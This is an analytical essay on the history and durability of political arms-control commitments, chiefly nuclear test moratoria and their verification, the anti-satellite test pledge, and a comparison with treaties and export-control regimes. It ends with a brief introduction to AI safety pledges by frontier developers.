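Seismic stations on several continents can record a nuclear explosion within minutes, whereas a satellite cannot count the warheads inside a missile. A promise not to test should therefore be easier to sustain than a promise about warhead numbers, because other states would usually notice a breach. Nuclear powers have declared a *moratorium* on testing, a halt that each can usually end at will, in three periods, with mixed results. The halt of 1958 lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union stopped testing alone in 1985 and resumed after about 19 months. The halts that began in the early 1990s have mostly held since.

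### The halt of 1958–61

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and the fallout caused growing public alarm. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) says that President Dwight Eisenhower wanted a halt partly because it would improve America's image. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests, announced that it would stop.

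Before responding, the Western governments wanted to know whether anyone could check such a promise. Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the air down to one kiloton (the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT) and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two powers did the same. All three hurried through more tests that autumn, and the last Soviet ones took place in early November. After that, none of the three powers announced another test until 1961.

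Nobody built the control posts. Negotiators argued for years over who would staff them and how many inspections each country would accept. The Americans generally asked for 20 a year, while Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev often offered three and called anything more spying. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

Meanwhile, the promise weakened. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The American and Soviet armed forces both wanted to test again.

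On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming nuclear tests. It had carried out three by 5 September, when President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. A Soviet delegate later argued that his country could not let the United States keep its lead in weapons. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

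Moscow announced the breach itself, so detection was not the problem. But the Soviets had evidently prepared a large series of tests while the talks continued. The United States tested underground within two weeks, but didn't resume atmospheric testing until April 1962. Kennedy was worried about world opinion and needed British permission to use Christmas Island. In the repeated game described earlier, the delay k therefore has to include the time a state needs to respond to a breach as well as to discover it.

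### Gorbachev's halt of 1985–87

According to Bidgood and Revill, many officials in the Reagan administration remembered 1961 and were determined not to be taken in by another halt. Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States joined. He renewed the halt several times, last in January 1987. The United States carried out more than 20 tests in the meantime, and the Soviet Union resumed testing after another American test that February.

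The two countries were at different stages of weapons development. The United States was building new missiles and bombers and working on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, while Soviet modernisation had slowed. Some American officials also thought that the Soviet Union had tested unusually often just before it stopped. Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had "finished their tests" and that a joint halt would keep the United States from catching up.

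Reagan also complained about verification, but no Soviet offer of inspections was likely to change his decision, because in December 1985 he concluded that the United States would have to keep testing as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

Still, the halt led to some practical work on verification. In 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences let American scientists working with a private environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install seismometers near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Experts from the two governments held six meetings on testing between July 1986 and July 1987, and in 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site. Two older treaties that limited the size of underground explosions entered into force in 1990, and Bidgood and Revill think Gorbachev's initiative contributed to this. But the United States had already proposed mutual visits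 to test sites in 1984, so some of this work might have happened anyway.

### How the nuclear powers stopped

By 1990 the Soviet Union was struggling to test at all. Protesters in Kazakhstan had forced it to cancel many explosions, and the republic's government closed the test site there in August 1991. The last Soviet test was on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in October 1990. When Gorbachev declared another one-year halt in October 1991, as part of his reply to the American arsenal cuts, he was giving up much less than he had in 1985. Russia then extended the halt, and France suspended its own tests in April 1992.

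President George H. W. Bush wanted to continue testing, but Congress attached restrictions to a spending bill, which he signed on 2 October 1992. The bill also funded a giant particle accelerator in Texas, his home state, so a veto would have been awkward a month before an election. The restrictions had three stages:

- Until July 1993 the United States could not test.
- From then until the end of September 1996 it could carry out up to 15 tests, mainly to check safety features.
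- After that date it could not test unless another state did.

President Bill Clinton never used the 15 tests. Britain, which did its testing in Nevada, had to stop as well.

The other nuclear powers didn't all stop testing immediately. China tested in October 1993 and several times afterwards. France resumed in 1995 and tested six times before stopping for good in January 1996. The United States and Russia did not respond with tests, although each had made its restraint at least partly conditional on that of others. They could wait because both had tested far more often than France or China. France and China also presented their tests as a last series before a treaty.

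IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a history by an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, explains that negotiators in Geneva could not reach consensus on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. The treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only after 44 named states have ratified it. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ* (2026) reports that 35 of them have done so.

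| State | Last announced nuclear test | Position on the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | October 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| Britain | November 1991 | Ratified |
| United States | September 1992 | Signed; the Senate rejected it in 1999 |
| France | January 1996 | Ratified |
| China | July 1996 | Signed |
| India | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | May 1998 | Not signed |
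| North Korea | September 2017 | Not signed |

The halts are partly legal commitments for the states that have signed. Under the general law of treaties, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's purpose until it has made clear that it does not intend to ratify, though a statement is enough to do that.

### Why the halts lasted

The 1992 law better explains how the American halt began than why it continued. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which met the law's condition for lifting the ban. The law has not barred any president since then from testing, but each has kept the halt as a matter of policy.

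By then the weapons laboratories had another way to maintain old warheads. Under a programme that Congress set up in 1993, technicians take apart a sample of warheads each year and examine the parts. Physicists use supercomputers to calculate how an ageing or replaced component would behave, and check the calculations against laboratory experiments. In a *subcritical* experiment, for example, conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has continued such experiments since its last test, according to TAG24's *US says ready to hold low-yield nuclear tests amid explosive China charges*.

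The heads of the three weapons laboratories report each year on whether their warheads are safe and reliable and whether they need an explosive test to be sure. They have consistently said that they don't. Their answer carries weight because their predecessors pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy to resume testing. The programme also gave the laboratories money and interesting work, which reduced their reasons to oppose the halt.

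The United States probably gains more from the halt in nuclear testing than its rivals do. Its computer models draw on data from more than 1,000 tests, while China has carried out about 45. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that the specialists interviewed agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in knowledge. In the notation used earlier, computer simulation lowers T, the reward for testing alone, and the prospect that rivals would learn more lowers P, the American payoff if everyone tests. Both changes make restraint easier to sustain.

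President Vladimir Putin stated Russia's condition publicly in November 2025, when he said that Russia had no plans to depart from its obligations but would respond if the United States or another party to the treaty tested. Interfax's *МИД отметил, что РФ продолжает соблюдать свой добровольный мораторий на ядерные испытания* (2026) reports that the Russian foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026.

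### How a test comes to light

Although the treaty is not in force, its organisation has had a permanent staff in Vienna since 1997 and runs a network of sensors. The full plan has 337 facilities, and more than 90 percent are ready. It includes 170 seismic stations, 60 stations that detect very low-frequency sound in the air and 11 that detect sound in the oceans. Another 80 stations sample the air for radioactive material, and 16 laboratories analyse the samples.

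An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces a sharp first wave and relatively weak surface waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the surface waves are usually stronger. Analysts compare the first wave with the surface waves, and use the arrival times at several stations to locate the event. They can rule out an explosion if the event was many kilometres deep.

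Seismic waves cannot show whether an explosion was nuclear or chemical. To find out, analysts look for radioactive xenon, a gas that can seep out through cracks in the rock. North Korea's first test in 2006 had a yield of less than one kiloton, and the monitoring network was still far from complete. Even so, more than 20 of the network's seismic stations recorded the explosion, and a station in northern Canada detected xenon about two weeks later.

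Very small tests are much harder. For explosions in hard rock, a common rule of thumb links seismic magnitude m to yield Y, in kilotons:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton test would have a seismic magnitude of about 4.5, and a five-tonne test a magnitude of about 2.7, which is hard to distinguish from mining blasts and minor earthquakes. A tester can also set off the bomb in a large cavity, so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. In a 1966 American experiment, a cavity in salt weakened the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. A test of several hundred tonnes could therefore look like one of a few tonnes.

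In Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation, said its network can detect explosions of 500 tonnes or more anywhere in the world, while its designers had aimed for 1,000. He expects further improvement but said the network would never detect explosions with yields close to zero. In many regions it can detect explosions smaller than 500 tonnes, and governments supplement it with their own satellites and seismic stations.

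On-site inspections could settle some of the remaining doubts, but the organisation can carry them out only once the treaty is in force. Even then, 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each inspection. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that about 250 experts, including Russians, practised an inspection in Namibia in November 2026 with some 150 tonnes of equipment, and that this was only the third such exercise in thirty years.

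The staff contribute mainly by collecting the data and sharing it with all 188 signatories, so a small country does not have to rely on American or Russian accounts of what happened. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted the same legal position as the United States, but it completed the last of its 32 stations a month later and still sends the data to Vienna.

### India, Pakistan and North Korea

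India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing within weeks of their tests in May 1998. In February 1999 they agreed in Lahore that each would keep to its own moratorium unless extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests. Pakistan later offered to turn the two promises into a bilateral arrangement, but India did not accept.

Neither India nor Pakistan has tested since 1998. They watch each other closely, and each knows that the other would probably answer a test with one of its own. Since 2008, India has also had a strong commercial reason not to test, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened nuclear trade to it that year partly because of its moratorium. Some Indian scientists doubt that their country's largest device worked properly in 1998, so not testing may be a real sacrifice for India.

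North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, despite UN sanctions and a nearly worldwide norm against testing. It announced a halt in April 2018, shortly before Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump, and blew up tunnels at its test site. The talks failed, and Kim said at the end of 2019 that he no longer felt bound by the halt. North Korea resumed testing long-range missiles in 2022 but has not carried out another nuclear test, possibly because it learned enough from the first six.

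### The dispute over very small tests

The nuclear testing moratoria have no common text, so no document defines how small an explosion must be to not count as a test. During the 1958–61 moratorium, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT. The American government did not regard these as tests. In the 1990s the five original nuclear powers came to accept that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow no nuclear yield, but its text does not define a nuclear explosion.

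The United States has for years accused Russia of carrying out very small nuclear tests, and in February 2026 it accused China too. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon, 2026) reports that Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state, cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded by a station in Kazakhstan on 22 June 2020. Yeaw said it was almost certainly an explosion, probably in a large cavity. China called the charge "outright lies".

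By the rule of thumb above, an event of that size in solid rock would correspond to about five tonnes, a hundredth of the network's worldwide limit. Floyd said his organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but this cannot rule out a test that small. Researchers at CSIS found no unusual activity in satellite images of China's test site and no conclusive evidence of an explosion. The public evidence therefore does not establish that China broke its promise. The American government may have better intelligence, but outsiders cannot judge it.

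### From Trump's statement to late 2026

On 29 October 2025 (Washington time), President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for testing nuclear warheads. Some people thought Trump meant missile tests, which no test moratorium covers. The energy secretary soon said that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Putin told his officials to draw up proposals on preparing for Russian tests.

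Yeaw gave a different answer in February 2026, saying that the United States would test on an equal basis with China and Russia. That ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere but apparently not small ones underground. He added that future talks might cover testing and how to verify limits on it (Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026)). In March the under secretary of state, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like (Reuters' *State Dept* (2026)).

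Washington has announced only one large explosion since then, and it was chemical. On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) connects the experiment to the muffled testing that China is alleged to carry out. Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* reports that the explosives were in a cavity about 300 metres down and that Washington had still not said clearly whether nuclear explosions would resume.

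In late 2026 the moratoria are formally in place, and no state has announced a nuclear explosion for nine years. The American moratorium is the most uncertain. If the United States carries out very small tests, it can say that it is only matching what China and Russia already do, much as it stayed in the Missile Technology Control Regime while changing what the rules covered. Russia and China deny such testing, so they would probably treat an American explosion as the first breach. Floyd warned that one state's return to testing could lead others to resume testing or to test for the first time.

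### The anti-satellite pledge

In April 2022 the United States promised not to destructively test *direct-ascent* anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth's surface or an aircraft to a satellite without first entering orbit. Since 2007 China, the United States, India and Russia had each destroyed one of their own satellites in this way. The Russian test of November 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and astronauts on the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their return capsules.

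Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea made the same pledge within months. By late 2023, 37 states had made it, including every member of the European Union. Russia, China and India, the other three states that had destroyed satellites since 2007, had not. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the pledge. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Far more governments voted for the resolution than made the pledge themselves, although most of them have no anti-satellite missiles.

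Russia and China argue that the pledge leaves out too much. A state that makes it can still build anti-satellite missiles, keep them ready, and test them against an empty point in space. It can also develop lasers or satellites that attack other satellites. Russia and China want a treaty against weapons in space instead. The United States rejects this, partly because it sees no way to verify such a treaty. They can also point out that the United States showed it could hit a satellite in 2008, before making the pledge. Reagan made a similar complaint about Gorbachev's halt to nuclear tests.

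Sarah Erickson, in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, suggests strengthening the anti-satellite pledge through repeated UN resolutions, regular reports and voluntary exchanges of information. Supporters have passed only one resolution, whereas every year since 2014 Russia has put forward its own pledge not to be the first to place weapons in space, which gained two more adherents in 2025. That year Italy proposed considering a legally binding version of the anti-satellite pledge. Erickson also sees value in a statement of support from 54 companies in 17 countries. These companies have a direct interest because debris can damage their satellites. Their statement may help to spread the norm, but they can't commit Russia or China to it.

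The pledge has two advantages over most arms control promises. Radars would detect the debris of a destroyed satellite within hours, and the debris would threaten the tester's own satellites as well as everyone else's. No state is publicly known to have destroyed a satellite with an anti-satellite missile since November 2021. But there was also no publicly known case in the eleven years between the American test of 2008 and the Indian test of 2019, when there was no pledge, so five years without one are weak evidence that the pledge has changed what governments do.

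## What separated the commitments that lasted from those that lapsed

A single pledge, such as the one on anti-satellite tests, rarely shows why governments keep their word, because there are too many possible explanations. Comparing fourteen commitments helps, but they differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. The entries in the table below are partly judgements, especially those in the last column, which depend on what governments would have done without the promise.

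| Commitment | Reciprocity | Review meetings | Verification | Secretariat | Cost of keeping it | National law | Exists? | Followed? | Changed conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975– | Yes, across subjects | Yes | By private citizens | Since the 1990s | High for communist states | Little | Yes | By most, not Russia | Most in 1986–91 |
| Stockholm and Vienna Documents, 1986– | Yes | Yes | Inspections | OSCE's | Moderate | Little | Yes | In part | Probably, in peacetime |
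| MTCR, 1987– | Weak | Yearly | None | None | Lost sales | Strong | Yes | Mostly, except US drones | Yes |
| COCOM, 1949–94 | Among exporters | Weekly | Little | Small | Lost trade | Strong | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, 1996– | Weak | Yearly | None | Small | Lost sales | Strong | Yes | Apparently | Yes, through its lists |
| Proliferation Security Initiative, 2003– | Weak | Mostly exercises | None | None | Very low | Some | Yes | Hard to breach | Unclear |
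| Nuclear pledges of 1991–92 | Strong | None | Poor for warheads | None | Low at first | Little | Yes | Disputed | Yes, in timing |
| SALT II limits, 1979–86 | Strong | Private talks | Satellites | None | Moderate | None | No | Largely | Yes |
| Post-INF moratorium, 2019–25 | None | None | Offered, refused | None | Low at first | None | No | Disputed | Little |
| New START ceilings, 2026– | Offered, not accepted | None | Poor for warheads | None | Uncertain | None | Not as a mutual promise | Unknown | Unknown |
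| Test halt, 1958–61 | Yes | Treaty talks | Partial | None | High | None | No | Until 1961 | Yes |
| Soviet test halt, 1985–87 | None | None | Seismic | None | Moderate | None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test halts since the 1990s | Yes | None of their own | Good, except for tiny tests | Test-ban body | Low for the US | Some | Yes | Yes, with disputes | Probably |
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022– | None from rivals | None | Radar | None | Low | None | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |

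Eight of the fourteen still formally exist and five have ended. The New START ceilings never became a mutual commitment after the treaty expired.

### Reciprocity and meetings

Reciprocity mattered most when rivals limited the same activity. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing in 1985, but the United States did not join, and Soviet tests resumed after 19 months. Russia's moratorium on intermediate-range missiles, which no other government matched, ended after the United States had begun deploying such missiles. When the other side did reciprocate, as under SALT II and the 1991 Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, both governments gave up weapons, including a few they would rather have kept. But a matching promise did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961, because it wanted to catch up with the United States more than it valued American restraint.

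The export-control groups don't fit this pattern. A member can't realistically punish a careless exporter by selling missile parts itself, yet the MTCR has lasted 39 years, mainly because its members share an interest in keeping such goods from outsiders. Reciprocity can also speed up a collapse, as it did with the Vienna Document's data exchange after 2022.

Commitments with regular meetings tended to remain formally in place for a long time. In five cases, governments met regularly to review or adjust the rules, and all five commitments lasted at least 30 years. But the test halts and the 1991 pledges have also survived, without review meetings of their own.

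The meetings probably did more to keep arrangements in existence than to make governments comply. A government can end a moratorium with a press statement, but ending a group that meets every year usually takes a proposal and the agreement of the others. Meetings can continue without compliance, as they did among the OSCE states throughout Russia's war on one of them. Governments also tend to schedule meetings for arrangements they already expect to need, which explains part of the link between meetings and durability.

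### Verification

Better verification did not reliably make commitments last longer. The Vienna Document had the most intrusive inspections of the fourteen commitments, and Russia suspended those inspections when other states most needed them. When Moscow ended its moratorium on nuclear testing in 1961, it announced the decision, so other states did not need verification to find out.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran broke down even though inspection worked. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) classes it as a formal non-binding agreement, a type that often has the articles and procedures of a treaty without the legal force. Secretary of State John Kerry told Congress that getting a treaty through the Senate had become "physically impossible". International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. A new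 American president left the deal anyway in May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step. In terms of the repeated game, inspection had shortened the time needed to detect cheating, but the new US government valued the deal differently from the one that had negotiated it.

Verification more clearly affected whether governments believed one another. They could count silos, submarines and large explosions, so they mostly disagreed about details. But they have traded accusations for years, without settling them, about tactical warheads, which they could not count, and tests too small to detect. A promise that nobody can check may therefore last for decades, as the 1991 pledges have, long after the other side has stopped trusting it.

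### Secretariats and the death of organisations

The MTCR and the Proliferation Security Initiative have lasted for decades without a permanent secretariat, and the Helsinki process had none for its first fifteen years. COCOM had a secretariat but still closed. These cases suggest that a secretariat is unnecessary, but a larger statistical study suggests otherwise.

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) applies survival analysis to a random sample of 150 international organisations from 1815 to 2014. This method estimates how a characteristic changes an organisation's risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. In the full model for the years since 1945, organisations whose secretariats had more than 50 staff had roughly a ninth of the yearly risk of those with smaller secretariats (the coefficient is −2.22, and e^−2.22 is about 0.11).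 In the model for the whole period since 1815, they had a little under a quarter of the risk.

War between members, economic decline and the distribution of power among members had no significant effect on the risk of death. Clauses that let members withdraw, amend the text or interpret it loosely also had no significant effect, although negotiators often include them to help an agreement survive. For about their first 13 years, organisations with majority voting had a higher risk of death than those that decide by consensus, but after that their risk was lower.

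There are three reasons for caution about the finding on staff:

- States may pay for a large staff because they already value the organisation. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge this problem and claim only that size and survival go together.
- They had exact staff numbers for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the gaps concerned organisations that had failed. If the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, they coded the organisation as small. Some dead organisations may therefore count as small simply because few people wrote about them.
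- Most political commitments on arms are far below the threshold. The Wassenaar Arrangement had 42 members and 13 staff in their data. A dozen people can prepare meetings and keep records, but they can hardly campaign to keep the organisation alive, which is how Debre and Dijkstra think large staffs help.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, found that of 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005, 218 (39 percent) had ceased to exist by 2015. These had lasted 23 years on average. States replaced 61 of them with a successor, dissolved 58, and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48, or 22 percent of those that ended, fell into disuse.

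Security organisations ceased to exist more often than average, usually in periods of geopolitical upheaval, and states tended not to replace them. Technical and scientific organisations were much less likely to end. The MTCR and Wassenaar may have lasted partly because they are technical groups as well as security arrangements, since their experts kept revising the control lists while two members were at war.

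*What kills international organisations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of the deaths of these organisations since 1815. This fits Debre and Dijkstra's results, because a shock may start the crisis while the organisation's own resources determine whether it survives. In data on withdrawals from 532 organisations, von Borzyskowski found that members' exits in general did not lead to death, though the exit of a founding member could speed it up. When an economically powerful state left, the organisation often reformed or the state later returned. The American threat to leave the OSCE, made before the organisation's 2026 budget deal, may have had a similar effect.

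### Cheap promises and national law

How much a commitment demands at first is a poor guide to how long it will last. The Proliferation Security Initiative is the clearest example of one that should be easy to keep because it demands nothing. The MTCR's limits on large drones cost the United States little in 1987, when few countries wanted to buy them, but became expensive once there was a market. The SALT II limits forced both sides to retire working weapons from the start, yet both largely kept to them for seven years.

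National law is a stronger rival explanation. Members of COCOM, the MTCR and Wassenaar wrote the common rules into their own export controls, so COCOM's controls could outlast COCOM. Bradley and colleagues note that the United States uses a statute to carry out the Kimberley Process, a non-binding scheme against trade in diamonds that finance wars. They also cite bureaucratic habit as a reason officials keep non-binding commitments.

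The law in these cases binds companies much more firmly than governments, as the changes in American drone policy showed. National law did much less for commitments about a government's own conduct, such as the Final Act and the test halts. A 1992 US statute helped start the American test halt but has not required it since 1998. Funding for other research at the weapons laboratories probably mattered more.

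### When the weapon is no longer wanted

Bidgood and Revill, writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compare three unilateral steps: Gorbachev's test halt of 1985, the nuclear pledges of 1991, and President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969. They conclude that such steps may be more viable once weapons development or production has levelled off. In 1985 the United States was building a new generation of nuclear weapons and declined to join the Soviet halt. By 1991 both sides had largely finished modernising. In 1969 the United States had only a limited stock of biological agents and doubted that it needed them.

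These findings are hypotheses, because three American and Soviet cases can't support a general rule. The cases also differ in many other ways. Between 1985 and 1991, relations improved, the Soviet economy worsened, and George H. W. Bush, who had dealt with Gorbachev since 1985, became president. Any of these changes might explain why Gorbachev answered Bush within days while Reagan never matched Gorbachev's halt.

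The other cases support the finding only in part. Under SALT II both sides were bringing new weapons into service, but the limits let them do so if they retired old ones. In an annex to the UNIDIR study, Rabia Akhtar points out that the Indian and Pakistani test halts have survived repeated crises and rapid nuclear modernisation. Whether a commitment lasts seems to depend on whether the government still needs the particular activity it has given up, and India and Pakistan can build more missiles without testing another warhead.

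Bidgood and Revill think rivals are less likely to match a nuclear pledge today because nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals, and some are enlarging them. They expect better chances once funding and political support for these programmes level off. They suggest that a state hoping for a response should choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, and discuss them privately with the other side before announcing them. They also warn that the response may come late or indirectly, as it did after Gorbachev halted nuclear testing.

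### Would treaties have done better?

Many governments prefer treaties because they expect them to last longer. Several important arms control treaties ended or failed all the same:

| Treaty | In force | Means of checking | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Satellites | The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar; the United States later withdrew to develop missile defences |
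| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Inspections until 2001, satellites | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and withdrew |
| Open Skies Treaty | 2002– | Observation flights | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975– | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for years |

The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, longer than most of the moratoria but not as long as the Final Act or the MTCR. These treaties are well known partly because they failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often treaties fail, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests are still in force. The four cases do show that legal force alone will not stop a government that has decided to leave or cheat.

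Making commitments legally binding made withdrawal more orderly. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. A political promise can end at once, though the United States also took six months to exceed the SALT limits after Reagan announced in May 1986 that he no longer considered himself bound by them.

The INF Treaty's larger advantage was its detailed terms. It defined the banned missiles, required both sides to exchange lists of them, and let inspectors watch nearly 2,700 being destroyed. The 1991 pledges had no such terms. Non-binding agreements can include them, though, as the Vienna Document does with its exact thresholds, data exchanges and compulsory inspections. Governments are more willing to accept this much detail in a treaty, perhaps because they expect to be held to what they sign and negotiate accordingly.

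Biological weapons allow a more direct comparison between a political promise and a treaty. In May 1969 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a review of American policy on chemical and biological weapons. The president's scientific advisers reported that biological weapons acted slowly, were unreliable in the field and stored poorly. They recommended ending production and stockpiling and limiting research to defence. Officials on the National Security Council kept the chemical arsenal but saw little value in biological weapons for retaliation, since the United States already had nuclear weapons.

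On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons, apparently without first discussing it with Moscow. In 1971 the United States began destroying its stocks and converting its facilities, and it later invited the Soviet health minister to visit one of the facilities, which he agreed to do. A senior Russian academic later said that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

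The United States largely kept this promise, but in 1975 a Senate committee found that CIA officers had held on to a small amount of shellfish toxin despite the president's orders. Some Russian scholars maintain that American research on biological weapons continued after 1969.

Nixon's decision helped make a treaty possible. The Soviet Union had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but it accepted a separate ban on biological weapons in 1971. The two superpowers then weakened a British draft, and the convention signed in 1972 provided for no inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Russia acknowledged the programme only in 1992, 17 years after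 the convention took effect.

The unilateral American promise to give up biological weapons did better than the treaty banning them, which the Soviet Union, its most important violator, had helped to write. The American government had concluded that it did not need these weapons, while the Soviet government wanted them and could hide them, so the comparison does not show that the promise worked better because it was not legally binding. A treaty with inspections might have exposed the Soviet programme much earlier, but the Soviet Union would probably not have signed it.

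### Pledges that leave no record

The best-known promises are a poor sample of all the promises that governments make. Bradley and colleagues found that the United States had no central repository for its non-binding agreements, and that the few public ones were scattered across agency websites. The researchers sent records requests to more than 20 agencies and sued three departments to build two databases with more than 3,000 agreements in total. They left out promises without a joint text, which would exclude the 1991 nuclear pledges.

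A law that took effect in September 2023 requires the US government to report and publish some of its more important non-binding agreements. It exempts those made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so records of military commitments will probably remain incomplete. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts only organisations with a permanent headquarters or secretariat, partly because it is easier to tell when these have ended, so her data also omit the MTCR, the Proliferation Security Initiative and every moratorium.

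Suppose governments make 100 pledges. Sixty are easy because they promise what the governments already meant to do, and governments keep 54 of these. The other 40 are hard, and governments keep 12. The true success rate is therefore 66 percent. If half of the 34 broken pledges leave no record, a researcher finds 66 kept and 17 broken, a success rate of about 80 percent. At most 12 of the 66 kept pledges changed what a government did.

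Researchers have tried to measure compliance more systematically for the Group of Seven, whose leaders issue long lists of non-binding pledges at their yearly summits. In 1992 the economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels published a study of the economic pledges made from 1975 to 1989. They looked mainly at results, such as whether inflation had moved as promised, and found that governments had fulfilled roughly a third of what they had pledged. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto instead scores whether each government has acted on a pledge, and its averages are usually around three-quarters. The scores differ partly because a government can act as promised and still miss its target. Neither method shows what the governments would have done without the summit.

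### Do agreements only follow good relations?

Sceptics argue that cooperation produces agreements, rather than the reverse. Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and national interest, expect institutions to change when the interests of powerful states do, though perhaps with some delay. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, notes that some agreements demand little or "simply ratify the status quo ante". A long record of compliance may therefore only mean that the signatories' interests stayed the same.

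The timing of the East–West commitments supports the sceptics. The Stockholm Document, the nuclear pledges and the lasting test halts came between 1986 and the early 1990s, as relations improved. Much of this cooperation broke down after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Bidgood and Revill think unilateral steps can help build trust, but they also conclude that the other side will read those steps correctly only if a fair amount of trust already exists.

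But relations between the parties did not always predict whether a commitment would last. COCOM closed because relations with Russia had improved. The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to the SALT II limits during some of the most hostile years of the Cold War, and India and Pakistan have not tested nuclear weapons since 1998 despite repeated crises.

Hostility alone can't explain which commitments Russia has dropped since 2022 and which it has kept, because its relations with the West have been very bad throughout. It stopped sending other states the yearly data on its armed forces and suspended its participation in New START. But it said it would stay within New START's central limits, kept sending data from its nuclear-test monitoring stations to Vienna, and stayed in the MTCR and Wassenaar.

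The likely gains and losses for each government better explain which commitments lasted. Russia's troop lists could help Ukraine's army, so Russia had more to lose by sharing them once the war began. Data from the monitoring stations are of little use to an enemy, and a general return to nuclear testing could benefit the United States or China. Membership of the export-control groups lets Russia block new rules that would mostly be used against it. Bad relations therefore put more pressure on promises to give a rival something useful than on promises that stop the rival from doing something a government fears.

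## AI pledges by governments, companies and researchers

Governments made all the commitments compared so far, and those commitments covered things that governments owned or licensed. Private companies own most of the AI systems that now cause concern, so many AI pledges come from *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. These companies made some pledges to governments and others to the public. Researchers have made a few pledges as well. The oldest of the well-known pledges dates from 2018 and most are less than four years old, so none has been tested for as long as the Helsinki Final Act or the MTCR.

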